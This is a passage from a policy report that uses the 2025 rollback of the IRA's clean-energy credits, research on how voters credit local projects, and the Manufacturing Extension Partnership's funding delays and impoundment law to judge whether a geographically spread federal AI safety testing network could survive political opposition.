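- Companies could keep selling their credits to other firms throughout the phase-out, which helps developers that owe too little tax to use the credits themselves.

House leaders then made the cuts harsher to satisfy members who wanted more savings. Grist reported that the new version would require most clean power projects to break ground within 60 days and start supplying electricity by the end of 2028.

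The bill passed on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Thirteen of the 14 voted yes, and the bill would have failed if one of them had switched. The fourteenth, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had intended to support the bill, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. The two Republicans who voted no were worried about the deficit, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn't vote for Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'* (2025).

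Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain the most investment from the manufacturing credit, and Olorunnipa reports that all 17 voted for the bill. Two weeks later, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to fix the bill, according to Brugger (2025) in *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*.

The Senate approved its own version on July 1 by 51 votes to 50, and the House accepted it two days later by 218 to 214. The forecast was right about only one of the Oxford 32, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who voted no. He blamed the Senate's changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania's Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick is the lone Pa. GOP vote* (2025). His district had no clean-energy investment in Mihan and Fankhauser's data, so local money does not explain his vote.

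Brian Babin, a sponsor of the bill to authorize the federal AI center, also voted for repeal. Companies had announced about $5 billion of clean-energy projects in his district.

### What Congress cut and what it kept

Congress didn't repeal all the clean-energy credits, even though the votes suggest that local money had no influence. The estimates in the table come from both parts of the Congressional Research Service analysis and run to 2033 or 2034, depending on the credit. A minus sign means the change saves the government money.

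| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Change in federal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars and trucks | Ended the credits for vehicles bought after September 2025 | −$189.7 billion |
| Home solar and efficiency upgrades | Ended the credits after 2025 | −$98.6 billion |
| Wind and solar power | Required projects to start construction by July 4, 2026, or produce power by the end of 2027 | −$152.2 billion, including smaller changes for other clean power |
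| Clean-energy manufacturing | Shortened the credit for wind parts and critical minerals | −$48.8 billion, about half the credit's cost |
| Hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction from the end of 2032 to the end of 2027 | −$5.9 billion |
| New nuclear, geothermal and hydropower plants | Kept the full credit for plants that start construction before 2033 | No separate estimate |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept the credit | $0 |
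| Carbon capture | Raised the credit for reused carbon by about 40 percent | +$10.9 billion |
| Biofuels | Extended the credit from 2027 to 2029 | +$25.7 billion |

Credits for factories fared better than credits for consumers. Solar and battery factories kept their credits on the original schedule, while people buying electric cars lost theirs within three months. This fits the idea that a factory with employees has better defenders than millions of scattered buyers. But those buyers were also the battery factories' customers, so keeping the factory credit only partly protected the factories.

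### What the moderates won

A few senators got more than the 14 House members did. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, John Curtis of Utah, and Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa negotiated changes during the last days of the Senate debate. According to *Last-gasp megabill negotiations eased assault on renewables* (Davidson, Cama and Portuondo, 2025), leaders dropped a new tax on wind and solar projects, which had appeared in the bill only that weekend. The leaders also let projects that started construction within a year keep the full credit, and gave developers until the end of 2025 to comply with the limits on Chinese parts.

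The final law also let companies keep selling most credits, according to EY (2025), so the House moderates got at least part of each change they had asked for in May. But those changes were modest and mostly made it easier to use credits that were about to end. Ernst's more generous amendment would have covered wind and solar projects started by the end of 2027, but it never got a vote, according to Latitude Media's *The clean energy takeaways of the reconciliation bill*. Soon after signing the bill, President Trump ordered the Treasury to define the start of construction more strictly.

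*Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025), by the climate policy group C2ES, estimates that the final bill preserved 661,430 jobs. C2ES worked on the estimate with a consulting firm. The figure is implausibly exact, and it compares the law with a harsher Senate draft, not with the IRA as it stood before the bill.

Local interests mattered in these talks. Iowa is one of the country's top producers of wind power, and Grassley has defended the industry for years. Murkowski had unusual influence because leaders needed her vote to pass the bill. But she, Curtis, Ernst and Grassley all voted yes. Susan Collins of Maine voted no and cited the energy provisions among her reasons.

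### Party loyalty and the single bill

Commentators disagree about how much the repeal proves. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* calls it "the nail in the coffin" for the theory that green investment builds its own political support. In *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, the political scientist Nils Kupzok (2025) says he still thinks the IRA's approach is the most promising way to build a lasting coalition. They disagree partly about whether local money has little political influence in general or just lost under unusually bad conditions.

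Trump had called the law a "scam", and he threatened to support primary challengers against Republicans who opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Economic Policy Shift as House Passes Tax Bill*. Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to the bill partly because of energy projects in his state. Trump attacked him in public, and Tillis announced that he wouldn't run for reelection. Few of his colleagues would have wanted to take the same risk to protect energy projects in their own states.

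The IRA was also at risk because only one party had passed it. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress is more likely to repeal such laws. By October 2024, House Republicans had voted 53 times to repeal parts of the IRA, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*. Those votes predicted what happened in 2025 better than the locations of the investments did.

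Party loyalty explains why supporters of the wind and solar credits gave in, but not why Congress extended the biofuel credit, since Corn Belt members faced the same president and party leaders.

The credits were also only one part of a bill that extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts and paid for border security and the military. A Republican who wanted to save a solar factory would have had to vote against all of that. According to Grist, some moderates from New York and other high-tax states gave up the clean-energy credits in exchange for a bigger federal deduction for state and local taxes. The limit rose from $10,000 to $40,000, a benefit their constituents would get right away.

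But packing everything into one bill can also help a small group if leaders need its votes. House Republicans had learned this in April 2023, when their leaders wrote a bill to raise the debt limit and repeal most of the IRA's clean-energy credits. They could lose only four votes. Eight Midwesterners refused to support the bill until it spared biofuels, according to *The "Great Eight"* (Ward, 2023). Ward worked for the ethanol company POET, which had a stake in telling the story this way, but news reports agree on the main events. Leaders reopened the bill in the middle of the night and restored the biofuel credits, and it passed 217 to 215.

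Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, had similar concerns about the wind and solar credits. She met with the speaker, said she "felt heard", and voted yes without winning any changes, according to *House passes debt bill with more clean energy cuts* (Dumain and Brugger, 2023). The Iowans had said they would vote against any bill that ended their credits, and the speaker believed them. The 21 lawmakers who wrote in March 2025 made no such threat.

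Rebelling over the 2023 bill was easier because it had no chance of getting past a Democratic Senate and president. Still, the episode suggests that eight members who will vote no are more useful than 21 who sign a letter. Supporters of a regional AI safety program should therefore count how many members would vote to defend it. Testing centers in thirty states might lead all sixty of those states' senators to write letters of support without any of them voting against their party's main bill.

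The 38 members who wanted full repeal warned that if every group of Republicans kept defending its favorite credits, the whole law might survive. That would have been the bargain Weingast described, in which lawmakers protect one another's projects, but it did not form in 2025. The Midwesterners had already secured the biofuel credits, and even the solar industry split. A group of solar manufacturers backed the Senate's proposed tax on wind and solar projects, which might have pushed developers to buy American parts, while developers saw it as a disaster.

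### A separate vote on solar tariffs

Local businesses seem to have had more influence in 2023, when the House held a separate vote on solar tariffs. The Biden administration had blocked new tariffs on solar panels that might have come from Chinese firms. A resolution to overturn that decision would have helped American factories that compete with imports but raised costs for developers who install imported panels. The House passed it 221 to 201, with 12 Democrats and 8 Republicans voting against their party's position. Biden vetoed it.

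Nathan Mariano, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared the votes with the locations of solar businesses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, published his analysis as *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* For each additional solar factory in a district, the representative was more than twice as likely to vote for the tariffs. Factories especially helped explain which Democrats broke with Biden. The number of solar developers in a district had no significant link with the vote.

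This is a good reason not to conclude from the IRA that local jobs never matter. Still, only 20 members voted against their party, and districts with solar factories may favor tariffs for other reasons, such as a history of losing manufacturing jobs to imports. The vote was also easy to explain to constituents, because a Democrat could support the tariffs as a way to protect American workers from China without giving up the rest of the party's program.

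A 2025 Senate vote is a rough test of whether separating the issues would have saved the IRA's credits. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, proposed keeping the credit for builders of energy-efficient homes. Her amendment failed by 49 votes to 51, according to the Office of Sen. Jeanne Shaheen's *Summary of Select Clean Energy Provisions*. Democrats had only 47 seats, so at least two Republicans must have supported it, slightly better than the credits' supporters did in the House. Because home builders work everywhere, the vote is weak evidence of how members would vote when one large factory was at stake.

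A proposal to close the federal AI center could come up as an amendment to a spending bill or as one line in a huge budget deal. Senators from states with testing sites could oppose an amendment without doing their party much harm. With a budget deal, they would have to decide whether forty jobs were worth voting against the whole thing.

### Too much money and too little time

The IRA's success made it more tempting to cut. Congress's budget analysts first estimated that the tax credits would cost $271 billion over ten years. By January 2025, they expected the clean-energy subsidies to cost about $825 billion over the following decade, because companies were claiming far more than forecast. Every new factory gave someone a reason to defend the law, but it also increased the savings from repeal, which Republicans needed to help pay for their tax cuts. The federal AI center doesn't have this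 problem, because closing it would save almost nothing.

Supporters also blame the timing of the repeal. Congress repealed much of the law less than three years after passing it, and at the end of 2024 companies had yet to spend almost two-thirds of the total they had invested or announced. Josh Freed of the think tank Third Way told Grist that the money hadn't yet "become part of the fabric of communities". Many residents didn't know about the law, so their representatives could vote to repeal it without much fear of a backlash.

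More time might have helped, but it probably would not have changed the result by itself. Carter's district already had seven projects with 4,462 jobs linked to the law, and he still voted for repeal. Iowa's wind industry was established long before the IRA, yet its senators won only a one-year grace period for new projects. A new AI testing center would have the same weakness at first, since it might employ only a handful of people when the next president takes office in January 2029.

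### Why some credits survived

The surviving credits mostly went to industries that Republicans already liked. Nuclear power has support in both parties. Geothermal energy uses some of the same drilling skills as oil and gas, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright publicly defended its credits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025). Wind turbines and electric cars, by contrast, had become symbols of the Democrats' climate policy, and Trump mocked both during his campaign.

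Several of the winners also had strong lobbies before the IRA, so the IRA did not create these defenders. Ethanol uses more than 60 percent of Iowa's corn, according to a statement by the state's governor in Bleeding Heartland's *Iowans back debt ceiling plan, after winning concession on biofuels*. The higher carbon-capture credit helps oil companies that pump carbon dioxide into old wells to extract more oil. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts biofuels, carbon capture, nuclear power, and oil and gas as the bill's "consistent winners".

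Neither explanation covers every case. Wind power had an old and powerful lobby too, but its image seems to have hurt it more than its lobby helped. Solar factories kept their credit even though Trump disliked solar power, perhaps because Republicans could defend the factories as a way to compete with China.

Geothermal energy is the most useful comparison for AI safety because it was never a large source of local jobs. It produced 0.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, yet it kept its tax credits while far larger industries lost theirs. The federal AI center is also small and has supporters in both parties. But Republicans kept geothermal's credits while their own energy secretary was defending them, so the credits' survival is not evidence that a small program could withstand a president who wanted to end it.

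## Whether residents notice local projects and credit the policy

In 2023, the political scientist Alexander Gazmararian visited Weirton, West Virginia, an old steel town that was getting a battery plant of the kind the IRA subsidized. When he asked a local politician who was responsible for the plant, the politician laughed and named Baby Dog, the governor's dog, which had its own seat at ribbon-cuttings. Gazmararian told the story in Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed* and said that nobody he met in Weirton knew the IRA had played a role.

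Residents could see the plant and the jobs it offered, but they couldn't trace them to the federal policy behind the plant. Douglas Arnold's conditions for voters to respond require both visibility and traceability. Hamel (2025), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, adds that even well-informed voters have no reason to reward one party over the other for a policy that both support.

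People in Kansas would similarly have to know that the testing center ran on federal money before they could object to Congress taking the money away.

### Government paychecks in the 1930s

Hamel compared two New Deal jobs programs that built schools, roads and other public works. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) hired workers itself and paid them with Treasury checks. The Public Works Administration (PWA) paid private contractors, who did their own hiring. Only about 35 percent of the PWA's money went to wages at the building sites. Much of the rest went to materials, so many of the people who owed their jobs to the program worked in distant factories and had no way of knowing that the program supported them.

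Counties at the 90th percentile of WPA funding moved about 1.5 percentage points further toward the Democrats than counties at the 10th percentile. PWA funding had no detectable effect once Hamel accounted for the counties' demographics. The WPA mostly hired unskilled, unemployed people, who may have been more grateful for a job. But a comparison limited to school construction in California, where the two workforces were more alike, showed a similar but less clear difference.

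This is an argument for putting the forty testers in Kansas on the federal payroll. If the government gave the university a grant instead, the university would pay them, and their neighbors would probably think of the center as a university laboratory. Even so, the WPA employed more than 8 million people and shifted votes only slightly, so forty federal jobs would have no measurable effect on an election.

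Voters may not always need to recognize a benefit as coming from government to reward the politicians behind it. In *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders’ Electoral Fortunes?*, Rendleman and Yoder studied state tax credits for low-paid workers, many of whom don't think of the credit as a government benefit. Governors who introduced one still gained votes and approval, but the gains faded after the first few years.

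### Who noticed the clean-energy projects

The most detailed evidence on the IRA comes from Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*. They surveyed 5,026 American adults online between March and November 2024 and matched each person's ZIP code to the nearest new wind or solar project and the nearest new clean-energy factory. They then compared people in the same state living at different distances from a project, adjusting for factors such as party, income and local unemployment.

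About 27 percent of adults said their community had received a clean-energy investment in the past year. The fifth of people living closest to a project were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to say so than the fifth living farthest away, a small difference for something as large as a factory or a wind farm. The result was statistically weaker for factories than for wind and solar.

Two of the three surveys also asked who was responsible for bringing clean-energy investment to the state. People near a project were no more likely to name President Biden than people far from one. The data can rule out an effect larger than about 7 points, but not a smaller one. Overall, respondents named governors most often. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* gives the split by party.

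| Share of people who held each responsible | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their governor | 49% | 55% | 46% |
| President Biden | 41% | 53% | 31% |

The question began "Thinking about your state", which may have helped the governors. The surveys also couldn't identify people who worked at the new plants, who should have been the most likely to know where the money came from. But *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, from the Center for American Progress, cites earlier research at a subsidized battery plant in Tennessee, where workers were largely unaware of the federal support.

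One likely reason is that governors talked about the projects more than the White House did. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 clean-energy manufacturing projects announced between August 2022 and December 2024. Governors commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. The administration commented most just after the IRA passed, while governors continued to comment throughout the period. Companies commented on nearly every project and most often credited governors and local officials. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden.

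Politicians choose which projects to talk about, so these counts can't show that more speeches from the White House would have changed anyone's mind.

### Whether the projects changed votes

If residents don't connect a factory with federal policy, they have little reason to vote for the party that passed the policy. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) compared 2024 election results in counties that received private investment because of the Inflation Reduction Act with results in similar counties that didn't. It found no consistent reward or punishment in races for president, Congress and governor. The lack of punishment is still somewhat encouraging, since earlier studies found that voters tend to punish governments for major climate reforms.

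Other estimates for the presidential race are also close to zero. The Center for American Progress found that a county with four projects, the typical number, gave Kamala Harris about 0.11 percentage points more of the vote. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* found a gain too small to distinguish from zero. *Unrequited Love* found a loss of about 0.4 points in places where the IRA offered larger tax credits.

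The money can matter in some places even when its average effect is near zero. Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, found that investment moved the vote 2 to 3 points toward the Democrats in counties that faced heavy import competition and also had industries threatened by the shift away from fossil fuels. In Michigan, the effect weakened with distance from the investment site. This resembles Thorpe's finding that military spending has more influence in places that depend on it.

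The federal AI center needs people to support the program rather than the party that created it, and the evidence on that kind of support is more encouraging. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) compared fossil-fuel areas where the IRA offered larger renewable-energy credits with similar areas that had only the standard credits. In the areas with larger credits, support for state renewable-energy requirements rose by an extra 5 percentage points. Among Republicans who described their party loyalty as "not strong", it rose by 10.5 points, from a base of about 50 percent. Support for other environmental rules didn't rise in the same way, so residents seem to have come to favor renewable energy in particular. People can evidently come to like a local industry without crediting any politician for it. House Republicans still voted almost unanimously to repeal much of the IRA,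 so this kind of support may not be vocal enough to protect a program by itself.

### Two battery plants

In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd describe interviews they conducted around two Ford battery plants to find out why large local benefits had produced so little political support. The plant in Marshall, Michigan, was expected to create 1,700 jobs, one for every 78 people in its county. The plant in Glendale, Kentucky, was expected to create 5,000, one for every 22.

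Almost everyone Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed valued the jobs, but most didn't think the plants depended on federal support. Local leaders gave more credit to their states, which had helped pay for land, infrastructure and incentives for the companies. The leaders had a point, since Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the IRA existed. When the researchers asked about a possible repeal of the incentives, they heard that the money was already in place and "No taking away incentives is going to change that". In December 2025, after Congress had cut the credits, Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

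Leaders of the construction and electrical unions were the exception. They understood the federal role well, and one warned that ending the credits for car buyers would amount to "killing the electrical vehicle industry".

Members of Congress did little to explain the connection. Debbie Stabenow, a Democratic senator from Michigan, linked the Marshall plant to the IRA in a single tweet. Tim Walberg, the Republican who represented the area in the House, didn't mention the plant when Ford announced it, and later criticized federal support for electric vehicles.

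The plant's opponents were better organized. In August 2024, three candidates for the Marshall Township board ran against incumbents who had supported the plant, appealing to residents worried about its appearance and environmental effects. They won by wide margins, replacing the treasurer and both trustees. Nothing similar happened in Glendale, where the state had bought the land two decades earlier and the town had no elected officials for opponents to replace.

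Bergquist and Shepherd attribute the imbalance partly to who lived near the plants. Many future workers hadn't yet moved to the area or didn't know they would work at the plants. Construction workers were already on site, but they move from job to job and tend to be more loyal to their union than to any one project. People who disliked the plants already lived and voted nearby.

These are only two cases, both involving Ford, but a regional AI safety program could easily have the same problem. Before the Kansas center opens, most of the specialists it hopes to hire will live elsewhere. A small testing office might not bother anyone, but a large data center for safety research could attract opponents long before it had many employees to defend it.

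### Claiming credit or sharing it

Gazmararian thinks the Biden administration faced a trade-off. Putting the president's name on a factory makes the federal money easier to trace, but it also makes the factory a partisan symbol, which may make Republican officials less willing to support it. If governors and companies take the credit, both parties stay involved, but few residents learn that the project depends on a federal law.

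The Biden administration seems to have preferred to share credit. When its officials commented on a factory, they mentioned the bipartisan infrastructure law of 2021 in 71 percent of cases and the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) in 47 percent. Gazmararian and colleagues suspect that the administration was trying to keep projects in Republican and closely divided states from becoming a partisan issue, though they had no access to its internal discussions.

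Gazmararian told Heatmap that sharing credit may make climate policy more durable, as long as local groups explain the federal role, while his coauthor Dustin Tingley stressed the danger of politicians "standing behind the curtain", according to DeSmith. The repeal doesn't show which approach makes policy more durable, because Democrats never fully committed to either. They presented the IRA to some audiences as a Democratic climate law and to others as a way to compete with China.

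The federal AI center could avoid much of this trade-off because it doesn't need to win votes for a party. A sign at the entrance saying the US government runs the laboratory would show where the money comes from without naming a president.

Residents may also find it easier to tell who closed a center than who opened it. A governor, a senator and a university can all claim credit for a new laboratory, but if a president shuts it down, the staff will know whom to blame. Gazmararian and colleagues suggest that canceled projects may mobilize people more than new ones do, and they want researchers to survey places that lost projects after the repeal. Until then, their suggestion is a reasonable guess. The Affordable Care Act is the usual example of people rallying to a threatened program, but Gazmararian considers it a poor comparison with the IRA because health insurance affects people much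 more directly than a company's tax credit does.

### Ways to make the policy easier to see

Gazmararian mainly recommends investing in unions and civic groups that residents already trust, so that someone local can explain where the money comes from. In a separate survey, local leaders of the United Auto Workers said they could explain the manufacturing credit to their members, which shows that they are confident but not that their explanations work. One union leader told Bergquist and Shepherd that he had trouble persuading members that the Trump administration would roll back policies that helped them.

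Robinson Meyer, who interviewed Gazmararian for Heatmap, said that churches, schools and civic groups had received a lot of money for solar panels and batteries without much political benefit. Gazmararian replied that organizers had focused on groups that probably already voted Democratic and neglected the places where the factories were going. He may be right, but none of these studies tested whether funding a local group changes what residents believe, or whether it saves a program.

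There is better evidence for more frequent publicity. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Grimmer, Messing and Westwood, 2012) used experiments and data on real messages, and found that the credit legislators get for local spending depends on what they say about it as well as on the money itself. Later work by the same researchers, summarized in *Credit Claiming* (2025), found that the number of announcements shapes people's impressions more than the number of dollars.

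That should help a small center, since a representative can announce a $10 million laboratory as often as a $1 billion factory. But the representative has to want to talk about it, and Walberg didn't. The federal AI center would also have to produce something to announce, and it no longer publishes its research.

Bergquist and Shepherd also suggest steering projects toward areas with high unemployment, where potential workers already live. The IRA did a version of this by offering larger credits in certain areas, including those with a history of fossil-fuel employment and an unemployment rate at or above the national average. Balkir studied those areas and found that construction wages rose by 7 percent and that support for renewable energy also rose. The approach would be harder to use for AI testing, because an unemployed coal miner can retrain to build a wind farm much more easily than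 to test whether a model can help make a pathogen.

### Protection without voters

The public may not need to notice a program if the organizations it funds do. Companies and universities employ people to follow Congress, so they know which law funds them and when it is under threat. Gazmararian and colleagues conclude that if clean-energy spending does build political support, it is more likely to do so through organized groups than through voters.

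The repeal offers some support for this. It seemed to Gazmararian that the auto industry lobbied harder for the manufacturing credit than for the credit for people buying electric cars. Congress kept most of the manufacturing credit and ended the one for buyers. EPSCoR, the program for states that win little research money, has lasted since 1979, though probably few voters have heard of it. Its supporters are universities and the senators they lobby, and regional AI centers would have similar supporters.

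But lobbyists are more persuasive when voters are paying attention. As Gazmararian told Heatmap, a Republican whose constituents won't understand the consequences of a vote has less reason to defy party leaders for a company. A university president in Kansas might persuade a senator to add money for the testing center to a routine spending bill. It would be much harder to persuade the same senator to vote against a U.S. president of their own party if nobody else in Kansas knew what the center was.

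## Whether a president can cut what Congress has spread

Even if the university president gets Congress to fund the Kansas testing center in its annual spending act, the Commerce Department still has to sign an agreement with the university and pay it. Since April 2025, the department has often been late in doing both for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), the NIST program with a center in every state. MEP is the closest existing match for the network that supporters want for AI safety, and it is funded through the same spending bill as the federal AI center.

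### What the centers do and who pays for them

An MEP center advises small and medium-sized manufacturers. Its staff might rearrange a machine shop so parts move through faster, train the workers, or help the owner earn the quality and cybersecurity certificates that large customers demand. Most centers are nonprofit organizations, though universities and state agencies run some. The network has nearly 1,400 advisers at more than 450 locations, according to NIST.

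The federal government pays up to half of a center's costs, and the center raises the rest from sources such as its state and client fees. In a 2025 letter released by the office of Representative Case, a Hawaii Democrat, House members wrote that each federal dollar had produced nearly $25 in new sales for client firms. Such figures rely on clients' own estimates of their gains, so they are probably too high. Still, MEP has clients who will vouch for it, while AI testing has few.

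### Six requests to end the program

Congress created MEP in 1988 and at first limited federal support for each center to six years. It dropped the limit in 1998, when the network already reached every state.

By then MEP had survived its first serious threat. In fiscal 1995, MEP and the Advanced Technology Program, which helped companies develop risky new technologies, made up more than half of NIST's budget. Budget cutters then proposed ending both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2021). The technology program ended in 2007, and its replacement lost its funding in fiscal 2012, but MEP is still running. Having a center in every state probably helped MEP survive, but critics also attacked the technology program as a handout to big companies, a charge that was harder to make against MEP because it served machine shops.

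Congress has not always protected MEP. It cut the program from about $106 million to $39 million in fiscal 2004 at George W. Bush's urging, then restored the money the next year. Donald Trump asked Congress to end the program's federal funding in each fiscal year from 2018 to 2021, but Congress raised it from $130 million to $150 million over that period.

Trump tried again in his second term, requesting no money for the program in fiscal 2026 or 2027. Congress refused him for the fifth time by providing $175 million for 2026, and the House committee's bill for 2027 contains the same amount. This is better evidence for spreading money than most weapons programs provide, because Congress repeatedly funded a program the president wanted to eliminate, including when his own party controlled both chambers.

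### Ten centers lose their funding for two weeks

On April 1, 2025, NIST told ten centers that it would not renew their funding. They were in Delaware, Hawaii, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, Nevada, New Mexico, North Dakota and Wyoming. Six of those states voted for Trump in 2024 and four for Kamala Harris.

Contract dates explain the list better than politics does. IndustryWeek's *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Face Uncertain Future as Trump Pulls Funding* reports that all ten agreements expired at the end of March and that the others were due to expire in batches over the next year. If NIST had treated each batch the same way, the whole network would have lost its federal money within a year, without a vote in Congress.

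NIST explained it was moving money and staff to emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence. AI safety programs might benefit from that priority today, but a later administration could cut them off with the same kind of letter.

The centers urged their clients to contact lawmakers. Democratic senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on April 8, and House members sent their own letter. Schoenberger reported in *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Regain Funding, for Now* that about two weeks after the cutoff, NIST agreed to fund all ten centers until the end of the fiscal year, less than six months away, while it would "continue to evaluate plans for the program". NIST gave no reason except "further review and consideration", but the complaints most likely explain the reversal.

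### Payments that came late

In June 2025, Lutnick told a Senate hearing that MEP was "outdated". Three weeks later, NIST wrote to 11 centers whose new agreements were due to begin on July 1. They would receive a full year's money only if they accepted new conditions, including a plan to close their programs the following year. Until NIST approved the revised agreements, each center could spend only one month's worth of its award.

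Several centers sent in the agreements, but NIST had approved none by December 18, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell and Merkley Lead Senate Democrats in Demanding Answers*. In a letter that day, 29 senators complained that about 90 percent of the centers had laid off staff or frozen hiring. They also asked for a list of what each center had received. No Republican signed the letter, although every state is supposed to have a center.

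The administration was also dismantling the office that manages the network. On October 10, during a government shutdown, NIST's acting head told MEP's federal employees that he was eliminating their positions. IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation* reported that centers with payments due in July and October had not yet received them.

Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 spending act, which became law in January, but the delays continued. The act provided the $175 million and barred NIST from reducing the number of active centers or restructuring the network, according to *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

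| When agreements were due | Centers affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2025 | 10 | NIST refused to renew them, then reversed itself about two weeks later |
| July 1, 2025 | 11 | They could spend one month's money and were still waiting for approval in mid-December |
| January 1, 2026 | 13 | NIST promised five a year's funding and signed with the other eight one or two months late |
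| April 1, 2026 | 11 | Two had contracts a week later, and nine did not |
| July 2026 | 13 | They were still waiting on July 2 |

The eight centers that waited in January served Washington, Idaho, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Illinois, New York, New Jersey and West Virginia. IndustryWeek's *8 States Return to Manufacturing Partnership Map* (2026) reports that NIST removed them from its online map because they had no active agreements, then restored them once they signed. That left only Alaska and California, which had no center, and Ohio, whose center NIST had suspended pending an audit that had taken more than 18 months.

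Kansas was among the first ten states to lose funding in 2025 and among the nine still waiting in April 2026. A late federal contract can also delay a state's contribution (IndustryWeek, *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts*, 2026). A center can then lose two sources of money at once, even though the matching requirement is supposed to give it more than one.

*13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo* (Putre, 2026) reported the July delay. That month, NIST opened a competition to run centers in 13 states and Puerto Rico, offering up to $46 million. On September 15, NIST (2026) announced more than $30 million in awards to centers in 11 states and Puerto Rico. Ohio regained its funding, with the state manufacturers' association replacing the state government as operator (Putre, 2026, *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored*).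 California, which could have won $15.6 million, got nothing (De Lombaerde, Scimeca and colleagues, 2026, *Add Certainty to Manufacturing's Wish List*). California's result isn't good evidence of political targeting, since Alaska, which usually votes Republican, also had no center in the spring.

By late 2026, most centers therefore had a federal agreement or a new award, and the network still covered nearly the whole country. Congress had kept MEP running, but many centers had gone without federal money for a month or two, and some for much longer. An award is a promise to pay over the coming year, so these totals overstate what the centers had received by then.

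### What the law allows a president to withhold

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars it had appropriated. The act lets a president hold back money in two ways, and each requires a message to Congress. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains the rules:

- **Deferral.** The president may delay spending to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where another law specifically allows it. Disagreeing with the program isn't a valid reason, and the delay can't last beyond the end of the fiscal year.
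- **Rescission.** The president may ask Congress to cancel money for any reason, including dislike of the program. Agencies can hold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress doesn't pass a bill approving the cancellation in that time, they have to release it.

An agency may also spend money slowly for ordinary administrative reasons, such as a competition that takes longer than planned. GAO calls this a programmatic delay and doesn't count it as impoundment. GAO found at least a partial violation in six of the ten recent decisions it lists, and none in the other four. One of those four concerned the Interior Department's pause in a large water-recycling program.

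None of the ten concerns MEP, and it isn't clear how GAO would rule. The act forbids delaying payments out of dislike for a program, and Lutnick's remarks and the October letter suggest that the administration did this. But NIST could say that the eight late agreements in early 2026 resulted from a slow competition. Congress had also prohibited reducing the number of centers, and a late contract doesn't formally do that.

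In a pocket rescission, the president takes advantage of the 45-day rule by sending the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Trump did this in August 2025 with $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, he did it with about $810 million in domestic spending on health, education and other programs.

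The House had already gone home until after the election, so Congress had little chance to act in time. GAO called the move illegal four days later. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, liked some of the cuts but expected lawsuits over the method (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

Pocket rescissions threaten NIST less than many other agencies, because Congress normally gives NIST money that doesn't expire. If a president held back MEP's money in September, it would still be available in October and under the next president. For the federal AI center, the more serious risks are delay and the loose wording of its budget, which lets an administration spend less on it without impounding anything.

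### Who can take the president to court

GAO can sue to make an agency release money, but it must first notify Congress and wait at least 25 days of session. It has sued only once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the administration released the funds. A GAO spokesperson called another lawsuit a "last resort", according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*.

People who lose the money have trouble suing for it. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let the foreign-aid cancellation stand while the case continued. It found that the aid groups probably couldn't use the Impoundment Control Act to force the spending, and it gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are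 legal. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, lists courts among those that have found the administration's withholding illegal. Some lower courts have, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

Organizations that lose an existing grant may also be unable to get it restored in court. In two orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that many challenges to canceled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money disputes with the government. That court can award damages but usually can't order an agency to keep a grant running, so a university might recover its money years after its testing team had left.

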